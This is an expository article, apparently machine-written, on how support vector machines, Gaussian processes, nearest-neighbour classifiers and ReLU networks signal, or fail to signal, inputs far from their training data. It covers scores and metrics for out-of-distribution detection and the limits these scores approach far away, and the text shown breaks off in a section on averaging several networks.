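# How support vector machines, Gaussian processes, nearest neighbours and neural networks signal the edge of their training data

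## What it means for a classifier to signal the edge of its training data

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a row of measurements, to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns to do this from training data, which are examples labelled with the correct class. It then returns a class for any input of the right format, including inputs unlike any of those examples. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising such inputs. The usual method is to compute a number, called a score, from the fitted model and compare it with a threshold.

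Suppose the training data are a few hundred points on a plane, with a blue cluster centred two units to the left of the origin, an orange cluster centred two units to the right, and some mingling in between. A new point lies fifty units to the right of the origin, 48 from the orange centre and 52 from the blue one. A classifier that has to pick will probably pick orange, though anyone looking at the plot would see that the point belongs to neither cluster. Whether the model also produces a number that reflects this depends on how it turned the training points into a rule.

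A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Its output for a new point is a signed number, positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other. The boundary can curve if the SVM uses an RBF kernel. This kernel measures the similarity between two points, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the squared distance between them grows, and its length-scale is the distance over which it treats points as similar. The SVM's output is then a constant plus a weighted sum of the new point's similarities to some of the training points. Fifty units from the training points, those similarities are practically zero, so the output is close to the constant. The output isn't a probability, so practitioners often fit a small second model to convert it into one.

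A Gaussian process classifier starts from a probability distribution over functions on the plane. With an RBF kernel, that distribution favours functions that take similar values at nearby points. Training shifts the weight towards functions that fit the labels, which gives an average value and a spread at every location. The classifier uses the average to compute a class probability. The spread is narrow where there are many training points and wide where there are none, as around the new point.

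The k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training points and takes a vote among the k closest to the point being classified. With k set to ten, the new point's ten nearest neighbours will all be orange, so the vote is as unanimous as it would be in the middle of the orange cluster. But the program had to compute the distances to find those neighbours, and the distances are very large.

A neural network passes the input through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions to produce one or more raw outputs, called logits, which a last step turns into class probabilities. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels. The trained network contains the weights but not the training points. The training objective does not constrain the outputs in parts of the plane with no training points, where common designs often give a very confident answer.

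### Which inputs count as out-of-distribution

An in-distribution input is drawn from the same distribution as the training inputs, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is improbable under that distribution or outside its range. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, use nearly the same working definition. In their view, no universal mathematical definition exists, and without one there is no basis for proving that a method will detect OOD inputs. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cite a similarly vague definition from 1969, which describes outliers as samples that "deviate markedly" from the rest. They point out that someone still has to choose a measure of deviation and a cut-off for "markedly".

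The cut-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) images is hard to place. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) took the test photographs from CIFAR10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and brightened them in steps. A network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at the first step, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. These figures don't show at which step the photographs became OOD. Defining in-distribution inputs as those within the region that the training points enclose doesn't help either, because in spaces with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, even ordinary test images almost never fall inside that region.

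A more basic objection is that "improbable under the training distribution" and "probably from somewhere else" are different properties. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* with inputs on a line. Suppose the training inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 and the OOD inputs follow one of the same width centred at 2. An input at −3 is very improbable under the training distribution but far more improbable under the OOD distribution, so it almost certainly came from the training distribution. An input at 1.5 is quite ordinary for the training distribution but more likely to have come from the OOD distribution. Whether an input probably came from somewhere else therefore depends on the other distribution, and a model trained only on the training data has no information about it. The definition used here is improbability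 under the training distribution, which a model could at least in principle learn from its data.

Unfamiliar inputs also differ in kind. A covariate shift changes how the input looks but leaves its label valid, as when a classifier trained on handwritten digits receives typed ones. A semantic shift introduces a class that was absent from training, so none of the classifier's possible answers is correct. Li and colleagues give the example of an aeroplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. Researchers call a new class near OOD if it resembles the known ones and far OOD if it does not. In the two-dimensional example, a slight covariate shift would move the orange cluster half a unit upwards, a near OOD class might be a green cluster just above the other two, and the point fifty units away is far from everything. A score can flag that distant point but miss the green cluster, particularly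 if the cluster lies well to one side of the boundary between blue and orange.

### Four kinds of score

Confidence is the probability a classifier gives to its most likely class, and a low value is supposed to mark an unfamiliar input. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, so a high value is supposed to mark an unfamiliar input. With two classes, both scores always rank inputs by uncertainty in the same order. Using these scores to detect unfamiliar inputs relies on the conjecture, which RBC Borealis' *Out-of-distribution II* attributes to Hendrycks and Gimpel, that a classifier will be uncertain about a class it has never seen.

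Bayesian models keep a distribution over possible functions rather than a single function. Their posterior variance is the spread of the prediction at an input after training, and a high value indicates that the input is unfamiliar. A Gaussian process gives this variance directly.

Other models can produce a similar spread by making repeated predictions and measuring how much they vary. The predictions can come from several networks trained from different random starts (a deep ensemble), one network run many times with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), or a classifier refitted on fresh training sets. Bregman Information, a generalised variance, is one measure of this variation. Again, a high value marks unfamiliar input.

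The last kind of signal is a large distance from the training points, such as from the nearest point or the centre of the nearest class. The distance may be between raw inputs or between features, which are a trained network's internal representations of the inputs, usually from its last hidden layer. The choice matters because, as Salehi and colleagues note, two images can be close in their pixels but far apart in a learned representation.

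Most model families offer more than one of these scores, and the scores can contradict each other. The nearest-neighbour classifier assigns full confidence to its label for the distant point, but the distances it computes to choose that label are the clearest warning from any of the four models. A statement such as "nearest neighbours detect OOD inputs" can therefore be judged true or false only if it specifies the score.

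### Two sources of uncertainty

A classifier might be uncertain at the origin as well as at the point fifty units away. The clusters overlap at the origin, where blue and orange are about equally common, so a good model should give each a probability near one half. Uncertainty from overlap between classes is called aleatoric, and more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data would reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

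A single probability doesn't show whether a classifier is uncertain because the classes overlap or because it has no training data nearby. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a model that assigns all its probability to a coin being fair with one that treats every possible bias as equally likely. Both predict heads with probability one half. Similarly, a classifier's confidence could be one half at the origin, where training points from both classes are crowded together, or in a region with no training data. A detector that thresholds confidence will reject both points. D'Angelo and Henning therefore measure disagreement between plausible models. At the origin, all plausible models give even odds, so disagreement is low although entropy is at its maximum.

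Posterior variance and ensembles rely on the assumption that plausible models agree near the data and disagree away from them. Whether they do depends on which models count as plausible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a few labelled points and a query point on a plane. If only straight boundaries are allowed, every boundary that fits the points puts the query in the same class, so epistemic uncertainty is zero. If quadratic curves are also allowed, some boundaries that fit the same points put the same query in the other class.

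D'Angelo and Henning give an extreme example of this, a model class that contains just two functions, which differ everywhere. Enough observations in one small region show which function is right, and the uncertainty then disappears over the whole input space, including regions far from any observation. Li and colleagues argue more generally that unlimited in-distribution data would remove all uncertainty about a Bayesian network's parameters, and therefore its epistemic uncertainty, even though OOD inputs would still exist.

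In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case with two locations and a hidden flip of a fair coin. All training data come from the first location, where the labels are random and unrelated to the coin. At the second location, the label is the result of the flip. A million more observations at the first location leave the uncertainty at the second at exactly one bit, while one observation at the second removes it. By the usual measure, this uncertainty is entirely epistemic. But epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as uncertainty that more data can reduce, and more data of the same kind never reduce it here.

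These constructions differ in how strongly data in one place constrain the function elsewhere. The data constrain it completely when there are two fixed functions, but not at all in Young's example. For a model's epistemic uncertainty to mark the edge of its training data, the model has to be closer to Young's example. What it learns from the blue and orange points must leave the function largely undetermined fifty units away. This depends on the model's assumptions, and a user can't achieve it by collecting more of the same data.

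### Unfamiliar inputs and likely errors

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is easily confused with detecting mistakes, because people often want an OOD detector for catching mistakes. On the plane, a point at the origin is as familiar as a point can be, yet the classifier will mislabel it about half the time. A point somewhat beyond the right-hand edge of the orange cluster is unfamiliar, but "orange" may well be the correct label.

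Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, one that rejects every OOD input and accepts every in-distribution input, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would catch. In 18 tests the OOD images belonged to new classes. These tests favour the detector, because every prediction on such an image is wrong, so every rejection is justified. Even so, in at least half of them the detector missed more than 7% of the errors. The missed errors were all on in-distribution images. When the OOD images were altered versions of known classes, the detector also rejected many correct predictions.

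Real scores mix the two tasks in another way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) found that, with CIFAR10 as the training distribution, every method tested separated OOD images much better from correctly classified in-distribution images than from misclassified ones. So apparently poor detection of unfamiliar inputs may be partly due to the score responding to familiar inputs that are hard to classify.

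Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should test such detectors directly on errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) similarly criticises the field for promising to catch failures but testing on "outlier" labels assigned without regard to the classifier. They seem right for anyone deciding whether to trust a particular prediction. But whether an input lies beyond the edge of the training data is a different question, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the classifier labels that input correctly.

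### Measuring detection

Two figures summarise how well a score separates OOD inputs from in-distribution ones. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random in-distribution one. A perfect score reaches 1, and 0.5 is chance. A value well below 0.5 means that the score ranks inputs backwards, as happens when a model is more confident far from its data than among them. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. (The name stands for false positive rate and treats "in-distribution" as the positive answer.)

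For example, a detector might score 20 in-distribution and 5 OOD inputs by their distance to the nearest training point. Eighteen of the in-distribution inputs have distances below 1, and the other two have distances of 2 and 5. The OOD inputs have distances of 1.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8. The OOD input at 1.5 has a larger distance than 18 of the in-distribution inputs, those at 3 and 4 have larger distances than 19 each, and those at 6 and 8 have larger distances than all 20. The OOD input therefore has the larger distance in 96 of the 100 possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.96. A threshold of 2 accepts 19 of the 20 in-distribution inputs, or 95%. It also accepts one of the five OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 20%.

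If a single in-distribution input moves from 2 to 4.5, AUROC drops only to 0.94, but the threshold has to rise to 4.5, which lets three of the five OOD inputs through and raises FPR95 to 60%. A few unusual in-distribution inputs can therefore make FPR95 much worse while AUROC stays high. Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are in use. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that rejects 5% of in-distribution inputs raises about fifty false alarms for each OOD input.

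Unlike these figures, a derivation from a model's equations needs no test set. It can show how a score must behave as an input moves away from the data, for every training set that meets the assumptions, and a single counterexample can refute a general claim. But the assumptions may include exact Bayesian inference or an infinitely wide network, and the limit may lie farther from the data than any input a real system receives. In a two-dimensional toy experiment, one can compute the score at every location, plot it with the training points and refit the model as often as one likes, which makes failures easy to see. But a plane is easy to fill with data, and the results may not carry over to higher dimensions. D'Angelo and Henning attribute the good behaviour of a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel to its similarity to an estimate of the input density, and they warn that such estimates probably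 deteriorate badly as the number of dimensions grows.

Tests on real data address that difficulty directly, but they cover only the OOD datasets the experimenter picked. D'Angelo and Henning observe that the space of possible OOD inputs contains everything except the training distribution. An AUROC of 0.95 against photographs of house numbers is therefore evidence only about such photographs. Only further tests or a theoretical argument can establish how far the result carries over to other kinds of unfamiliar input.

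## Theory of models that store training points

Theoretical arguments are easiest to make for models that store training points and compare each new input with them. The support vector machine (SVM) and the Gaussian process compare points using a kernel, and the k-nearest-neighbour classifier uses distances. Each model's output is given by a short formula that shows how the output changes as the input moves away from all the data.

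The RBF kernel gives two points x and z the similarity

K(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²),

where ‖x − z‖ is the distance between them and γ controls how fast the similarity falls. Writers on Gaussian processes usually replace γ with 1/(2ℓ²) and call ℓ the length-scale. With γ = 2, which corresponds to a length-scale of half a unit, the similarity is 0.135 at a distance of 1, 0.0003 at a distance of 2 and about 0.00000001 at a distance of 3. So "far away" can begin only a few units beyond the outermost training point.

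### Support vector machines

The output of an SVM is

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b.

The sum runs over the training points xᵢ, with yᵢ equal to +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Training determines the constant b and the weights αᵢ, which are never negative. Many weights are usually zero, and the points with non-zero weights are the support vectors. The sign of f(x) gives the class.

Suppose the support vector nearest to x is at distance d. No similarity in the sum can exceed exp(−γd²), so f(x) differs from b by at most that number times the sum of the weights. With γ = 2 and weights that add up to 100, the difference is below 0.04 at a distance of 2 and below 0.000002 at a distance of 3. The output therefore approaches b in every direction away from the data.

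In the example with a blue cluster on the left and an orange one on the right, the clusters are close to mirror images, so b is close to zero and its sign depends on which points happened to be sampled. If orange is the positive class and b is +0.02, the SVM labels a point fifty units to the right orange, but it also labels a point fifty units to the left orange, even though the nearest training points there are all blue.

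One might instead use the magnitude of the output as a score, with a small magnitude marking unfamiliar input. This works if b, which the output approaches far from the training data, is small compared with the outputs on that data, but b can be large. For example, if an SVM must fit three training points on a line without error, a positive one at 0 and negative ones at −1 and +1, its output is +1 at the positive point and −1 at the other two. With γ = 2, b = −0.41, so the output is weaker far from the data than at any training point. With γ = 0.1, b = −6.5, so the output is much stronger far from the data than at any training point, and the score ranks distant inputs as more familiar than the training points.

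### Platt scaling

The usual way to turn an SVM's output into a probability comes from Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, who trains the SVM first and then fits an S-shaped curve to its outputs:

P(positive | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(A f(x) + B)).

A and B are fitted to make the labels as probable as possible given the outputs. Since f(x) tends to b, the probability tends to the constant 1 / (1 + exp(Ab + B)). This equals one half only if Ab + B is zero, and the fitting procedure does not push Ab + B towards zero because it uses only outputs at labelled points.

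The three-point example shows how much the constant can vary. With A = −2 and B = 0, the model has a confidence of 0.88 at each training point. Far away, its confidence is 0.69 when b = −0.41 but above 0.99999 when b = −6.5. A threshold on confidence would flag the distant input in the first case but not in the second. *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* (Lin, Lin and Weng) gives a fitting algorithm that converges in theory and avoids numerical difficulties, but better values of A and B still produce a single constant everywhere far from the training points.

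### Open-space risk and the sign of b

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, call the space far from known data open space, and argue that a classifier has no good basis for assigning a known class there. They propose open-space risk as a measure of how much a classifier does so. The measure uses a ball large enough to contain the training points of one class and a good deal of empty space. The classifier assigns part of this ball to the class, and open-space risk is the fraction of that part that lies in open space.

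A linear SVM has a straight boundary and assigns half of all space to each class. In two dimensions, if the boundary passes through the centre of the ball and the ball has ten times the radius of the region holding the training data, the risk is 0.99. It approaches 1 as the ball grows. Scheirer and colleagues also point out that one additional training example can tilt the boundary, which shifts it a long way in regions far from the data. Their remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the first and accepts only inputs in the slab between them. The slab's share of the ball approaches zero as the ball grows, but the slab extends forever parallel to the planes, so the machine can still accept inputs arbitrarily far from the data.

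With an RBF kernel, the boundary can close around a class, and *Open-Set Support Vector Machines* (2016) shows that this depends on the bias term b. The positive class occupies a bounded region if b is negative and receives all the empty space if b is positive. If b is zero, the result depends on the arrangement of the training points. In every case, at least one of the two classes is unbounded, so the sign of a single SVM's output cannot indicate that a point belongs to neither class.

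A one-vs-all scheme makes rejection possible. It trains one SVM per class, with that class as positive and all the others as negative. If every SVM has a negative bias term b, they all return negative outputs for a distant input, and the system can report that the class is unknown. Across 22 data sets, *Open-Set Support Vector Machines* reports a negative b in an average of 98.5% of one-vs-all SVMs, compared with 50.3% of one-vs-one SVMs, which each separate one class from one other.

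The paper explains informally that the negative examples in a one-vs-all problem outnumber the positive ones and come from several classes, so they tend to surround the positive examples. It illustrates this with two compact classes surrounded by a third, ring-shaped class. The SVMs for the compact classes have a negative b, and the SVM for the ring has a positive b.

Class sizes alone push b in the same direction. Suppose the kernel is so narrow that no training point is similar to any other. An SVM that fits every label then has b = (n₊ − n₋)/(n₊ + n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative points. With ten classes of equal size, b is −0.8 for one-vs-all and 0 for one-vs-one. In real one-vs-one problems with similar class sizes, the sign of b would depend on chance and the shapes of the classes, which is consistent with the observed figure of about half.

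The 98.5% is less reassuring for a whole system, because a single SVM with a positive b assigns all the empty space to its class. If the signs of b were independent, about one in six systems with twelve classes would contain such an SVM.

The paper therefore proposes a specialised SVM, which adds a term λb to the quantity that training minimises. This lowers b but makes the fit somewhat worse. In an ordinary SVM, the weights of the positive points must have the same total as those of the negative points, but here the positive total must be larger by λ. The user tries several values of λ and discards any that leave b at zero or above. The selected value is not proven to keep b negative when the model is refitted on all the training data, although it did so in every experiment in the paper. Users should therefore check the sign of b after refitting, as well as the software's sign convention.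 LibSVM subtracts its constant instead of adding it, so its constant has to be positive.

A one-class SVM avoids the problem by learning from the inputs of a single class, or from all the inputs without their labels. It looks for a function that exceeds a threshold ρ on most of the training points. With an RBF kernel its output is

g(x) = Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x) − ρ.

The one-class SVM outputs a sum of non-negative terms minus a positive offset ρ. Far from the data, the sum approaches zero and the output approaches −ρ, so the model rejects every sufficiently distant input. A low output indicates unfamiliar input, regardless of labels or class sizes.

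The guarantee doesn't prevent the other kind of error, rejecting familiar inputs. A one-class SVM with a very narrow kernel accepts little except inputs very close to its training points. Scheirer and colleagues describe this overfitting as a common complaint in earlier work, where kernel parameters were often chosen ad hoc. The guarantee also requires a kernel that falls to zero with distance, since a one-class SVM with a linear kernel accepts half of all space.

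### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process classifier keeps a distribution over a latent function, whose value at each location is a logit. In the two-class model of Williams and Barber (1998), in *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*, the logistic function σ(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) turns a latent value f into the probability of one class. Exact calculation of the distribution after training is impossible, so they use Laplace's approximation, which replaces it with a Gaussian centred on its peak. The latent value at a new input x then has

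mean m(x) = Σ (tᵢ − pᵢ) K(xᵢ, x)

variance v(x) = K(x, x) − qᵀ(G + W⁻¹)⁻¹q.

Here tᵢ is the label (1 or 0) of training point i, and pᵢ is the probability of class 1 at that point according to the latent function at the peak. The vector q contains the similarities between x and the training points, and the matrix G contains the similarities among the training points. W is a diagonal matrix with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The first term of the variance, K(x, x), is the prior variance, the spread before the model has seen any data. For an RBF kernel it is the same everywhere.

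A Gaussian process's predictive mean has the same form as an SVM's output but without the constant b. As x moves away from the data, every similarity goes to zero, and so does the mean. The term subtracted from the prior variance also goes to zero, so the variance returns to its prior value. The class probability is then the average of σ(f) over a Gaussian centred on zero. This average is one half because σ(f) and σ(−f) sum to one.

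This limit depends on the usual assumption that the latent function has a prior mean of zero. With a prior mean of 2, distant inputs would all get the same class probability above one half, and the classifier would have the same problem as the SVM.

*The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues, 2021) states as a theorem that, for a two-class Gaussian process with Laplace's approximation, the probability of each class approaches one half as the length of the vector q approaches zero. The paper's score is the entropy of the class probabilities, which is highest when each is one half. The paper also reports experiments on toy data and images.

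Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem holds in only one direction. It guarantees high uncertainty for inputs dissimilar to the training data, but an input with low uncertainty isn't necessarily in-distribution. If the kernel overestimates the similarity between an unfamiliar input and the training data, the model can give that input low uncertainty. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that Gaussian processes always give high uncertainty on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. The theorem supports this only for OOD inputs that are also dissimilar to the training data under the kernel.

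High entropy doesn't imply that an input is unfamiliar either, since entropy is also high where the blue and orange clusters overlap. The variance distinguishes the two cases, because it is high far from the training data and lower in the overlap, where training points are nearby.

In classification, though, the variance depends on the predicted class probabilities as well as the density of training points. The term W⁻¹ acts like observation noise and is smallest where the classes are hardest to tell apart. Its entry is 4 for a training point with pᵢ = 0.5 and about 11 for one with pᵢ = 0.9. A label that the model already predicts confidently gives little information about the exact latent value, so it reduces the variance less. The interior of a cleanly separated cluster can therefore keep a higher variance than an equally dense area where the classes overlap.

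The calculation is simpler in regression, where the model predicts a number and the noise level is fixed. Take a single training point x₁, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. The variance at x is

v(x) = 1 − K(x₁, x)² / 1.1.

The variance is 0.09 at the training point. One length-scale away, the squared similarity is e⁻¹ = 0.37, and the variance is 0.67. Two length-scales away, the squared similarity is e⁻⁴ = 0.018, and the variance is 0.98. By three length-scales, the variance is 0.9999. The variance thus marks an edge clearly but barely changes beyond it, so an input three length-scales away and one three hundred away get practically the same value.

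In Gaussian process regression with many training points, the variance at an input is the prior variance minus a weighted sum of the input's similarities to those points. D'Angelo and Henning liken this sum to an estimate of the input density, so the variance is, loosely, a constant minus that density. They caution that the argument does not carry over directly to classification, where the posterior has no such closed form.

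### What the length-scale decides

The regression formula for the variance contains no labels, so once the user has fixed the kernel and the noise level, the variance depends only on where the training inputs are. But instead of fixing the length-scale in advance, users usually choose the value that makes the observed labels most probable, so the labels also affect where the edge appears.

In the example above, the predictive variance at an input three units from the single training point depends on the length-scale. It is indistinguishable from the prior value of 1 with a length-scale of half a unit, 0.67 with a length-scale of 3, and only 0.17 with a length-scale of 10. If the label changes slowly across the data, a long length-scale is the right choice for predicting it, but the variance will then stay low well beyond the last training point.

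The effect is stronger when each feature has its own length-scale. In the two-cluster example, horizontal position predicts colour and vertical position is irrelevant. A good fit may reflect this by giving the vertical direction a very long length-scale, say 500 units. A point fifty units above the orange cluster would then have a similarity of about 0.995 to the points directly below it. The Gaussian process would label it orange with high confidence and give no sign that it is far from the training data.

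D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes to separate two handwritten digits at a time, using 1,000 images. They treated the labels as the numbers −1 and 1 so that they could calculate the posterior exactly, and used the posterior standard deviation as the score, with a high value marking unfamiliar input. Length-scales of 1, 5 and 10 gave almost identical test accuracies of 99.35%, 99.45% and 99.42%. The AUROC against images of clothing rose from 0.893 to 0.979 and then 0.990. Against the eight digits left out of training, it was 0.849, 0.892 and 0.884. Accuracy on the digits would therefore give a user almost no reason to prefer one of these length-scales, even though the choice clearly affected detection.

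Choosing a kernel by how well it fits the labels can also favour one whose variance does not signal the edge of the training data. For data with a repeating pattern, D'Angelo and Henning compared an RBF kernel with a periodic one, which treats inputs a whole number of periods apart as identical. The periodic kernel fit the labels better and had about half the test error, 0.014 against 0.029, although both figures varied considerably. But its variance stayed low far outside the training range, because it treated every distant input as identical to some location inside the range. If the pattern continues, the low variance is justified and the predictions will be good, but the variance is still useless for detecting inputs outside the range. The far-away limits derived here hold only for kernels that fall to zero with distance, and the kernels that correspond to common neural networks do not.

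### Nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour classifier has no kernel. As an input moves far from the training data in a fixed direction, its distances to the training points keep growing, but the classifier's vote becomes constant. Suppose k is 5 and the input moves away from the origin. When the input is a large distance R from the origin, its distance to a training point is approximately R minus how far that point extends in the direction of movement. The five nearest neighbours are therefore the five training points that extend farthest in that direction, and they stay the same as R grows.

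To the right of the two clusters, those five points are all orange, so the vote is unanimous at any distance. Straight up, the five highest points will probably include both colours, because both clusters reach about equally high. The vote can therefore stay split at any distance near the vertical line through the origin, which continues the boundary between the classes.

The votes split within a wedge whose width depends on how much the clusters' outermost points vary. If each cluster has 200 points with a standard deviation of one unit, I roughly calculate that the vote is unanimous in directions more than about eleven degrees from the vertical. Confidence is therefore 1 in nearly nine-tenths of all directions.

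The vote is then slightly worse than chance at detecting unfamiliar input. Suppose 10% of in-distribution inputs get split votes because they fall where the clusters mingle, and every OOD input gets a unanimous vote. If lower confidence counts as a sign of unfamiliar input, no OOD input ranks above an in-distribution one, and 90% of the pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution input are ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.45. Weighting the votes by inverse distance doesn't help, because the vote is still unanimous when all five neighbours have the same label.

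The distance to the fifth neighbour has none of these problems. It is roughly R minus a constant, so it grows without limit in every direction, including along the extended boundary. Unlike the variance of a Gaussian process, it still differs between an input at five units and one at fifty. Using the fifth neighbour instead of the first also gives some protection from stray training points, since one isolated point can't make the inputs near it look familiar.

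This score has no length-scale for the labels to distort, but it depends on the units of the features. Measuring one feature in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its differences by a thousand and makes it dominate the distance. A single threshold also works poorly when clusters differ in density. If blue points are typically 0.1 units apart and orange points 1 unit apart, a threshold loose enough for the orange cluster will accept inputs whose distance from the blue cluster is many times the usual spacing between blue points. A large distance is a useful warning only if ordinary inputs are close to the training points, and raw inputs with many features often aren't.

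Decision trees, like the nearest-neighbour vote, can give confident predictions far from the training data. They divide the input space by thresholds on single features and predict the class proportions among the training points in each region. The outermost regions extend to infinity, so a distant input gets the same prediction as the training points at that edge, which often all belong to one class.

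### Refitting and the far-away limits

The limits above imply that the variation of logits between refits on fresh training sets can fail as a score even for a Gaussian process. Each refitted Gaussian process gives a distant input a class probability of one half, which is a logit of zero, so the variation disappears where the posterior variance is highest. For an SVM with Platt scaling, the logit is −(Ab + B), and the variation is the amount this constant changes between training sets. For nearest neighbours, the vote is the same in every refit except near the extended boundary. A unanimous vote has an infinite logit, so any calculation has to cap it. The variation may rise just outside the data before it settles to these values.

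The table gives the value each score approaches as the input moves far from the training data. The entries for SVMs and Gaussian processes assume an RBF kernel, and those for Gaussian processes also assume a prior mean of zero.

| Model | Score | Value meant to mark unfamiliar input | Limit far from all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Magnitude of the output | Low | The magnitude of b, which may be small or large |
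| SVM with Platt scaling | Confidence | Low | A constant, equal to 0.5 only by coincidence |
| SVM with Platt scaling | Variation of logits between refits | High | The variation of −(Ab + B) |
| One-class SVM | Output | Low | −ρ, which always means rejection |
| Gaussian process classifier | Confidence | Low | 0.5 with two classes |
| Gaussian process | Posterior variance of the latent function | High | The prior variance, its maximum |
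| Gaussian process classifier | Variation of logits between refits | High | 0 |
| k-nearest neighbours | Confidence from the vote | Low | 1, except near the extended class boundary |
| k-nearest neighbours | Distance to the k-th neighbour | High | Grows without limit |
| Decision tree | Confidence | Low | The confidence of the outermost region, often 1 |

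## Theory of neural networks far from their training data

A neural network does not store its training points, so its formula has no term for an input's distance from them or similarity to them. Far from the training data, its outputs depend largely on the type of unit in its hidden layers. The most common type is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise.

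A ReLU is either off, outputting zero, or passes its weighted sum along unchanged. For all inputs that switch on the same units, the network is a chain of weighted sums, so each logit is a linear function of the input, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. These inputs form a flat-sided region. N hidden units have at most 2ᴺ on-off patterns, so there are finitely many regions. Each region is also convex, so a straight line that leaves it can't enter it again.

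Here is a small network for the two clusters. It uses only the horizontal position x, and a positive output favours orange:

f(x) = 2 max(0, x + 1) − 1.5 max(0, x − 1) − 3.5.

The network's two hidden units switch on at −1 and +1. The log-odds are −3.5 to the left of −1, 2x − 1.5 between −1 and +1, and 0.5x to the right of +1. There are no further boundaries beyond +1, so the log-odds keep rising by 0.5 per unit without limit. The confidence is 0.73 at the centre of the orange cluster (x = 2), 0.993 at x = 10 and 0.99995 at x = 20. A detector that treats low confidence as a warning would therefore rank the centre of the cluster as less familiar than a point 18 units beyond it.

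### The high-confidence theorem

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for almost every input x, the probability a ReLU network gives some class at αx tends to 1 as the factor α grows. On each linear region of the network, the logits are Vx + a, where V has one row of slopes for each class, and the theorem assumes that no region's V has two identical rows.

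The proof follows the ray from the origin through x. The ray can't re-enter a region and there are finitely many, so it eventually stays in one. In that region the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is its row of slopes. Let k* be the class with the largest vₖ·x. Its lead over class l is

α(vₖ* − vₗ)·x + aₖ* − aₗ,

which grows without limit whatever the constants are. The probability of k* is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead)), summed over the other classes, so it tends to 1.

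The small network also has directions in which the theorem doesn't apply. Straight up from the origin, x stays at 0 and the log-odds stay at −1.5, so the confidence is 0.82 at every height. This is one of the rare directions in which the scores of two classes change at the same rate. To the left, both hidden units are off, so the two classes have identical slopes, which breaks the theorem's assumption. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network breaking it in every outer region. Breaking it wouldn't help much anyway, because the confidence can stay high, as it does on the left, at 0.97 at every distance.

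The theorem covers convolutional and residual networks as well as fully connected ones, provided their units are ReLUs or similar. Rescaling the logits afterwards doesn't avoid this result. If they are all divided by 5, for example, confidence still reaches 0.99995, but at a distance of 100 instead of 20.

Some architectures can prevent confidence from becoming arbitrarily high far from the training data. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs separately for each input, keeps the later logits bounded. Batch normalisation doesn't guarantee this, because it only bounds the logits of the training set. Even with bounded logits, confidence can be high. If the logits can lie anywhere between −5 and 5, a two-class network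 can reach a confidence of 0.99995. Units that level off for large inputs have a similar weakness. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes the outermost regions of a network as extending either a linear function or a saturated constant indefinitely, and the data constrain neither.

How far away the limit begins matters a great deal for images, because pixel values have a fixed range and so no image can be infinitely far from the others. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR10 and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease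 progression* (2026) applies the theorem to medical forecasts, where the input that grows is time, and reports that predictions reach their limiting form within a few years of the last observations.

### Averaging over several networks

Five networks trained from different random starts will each give one class a probability close to 1 at a point far from the training data. If all five predict orange, the average probability of orange is also close to 1, and there is almost no disagreement. If three predict orange and two predict blue, the average probability of orange is about 0.6, and the disagreement is close to the maximum for two classes. Averaging therefore lowers confidence only in directions where the networks predict different classes.

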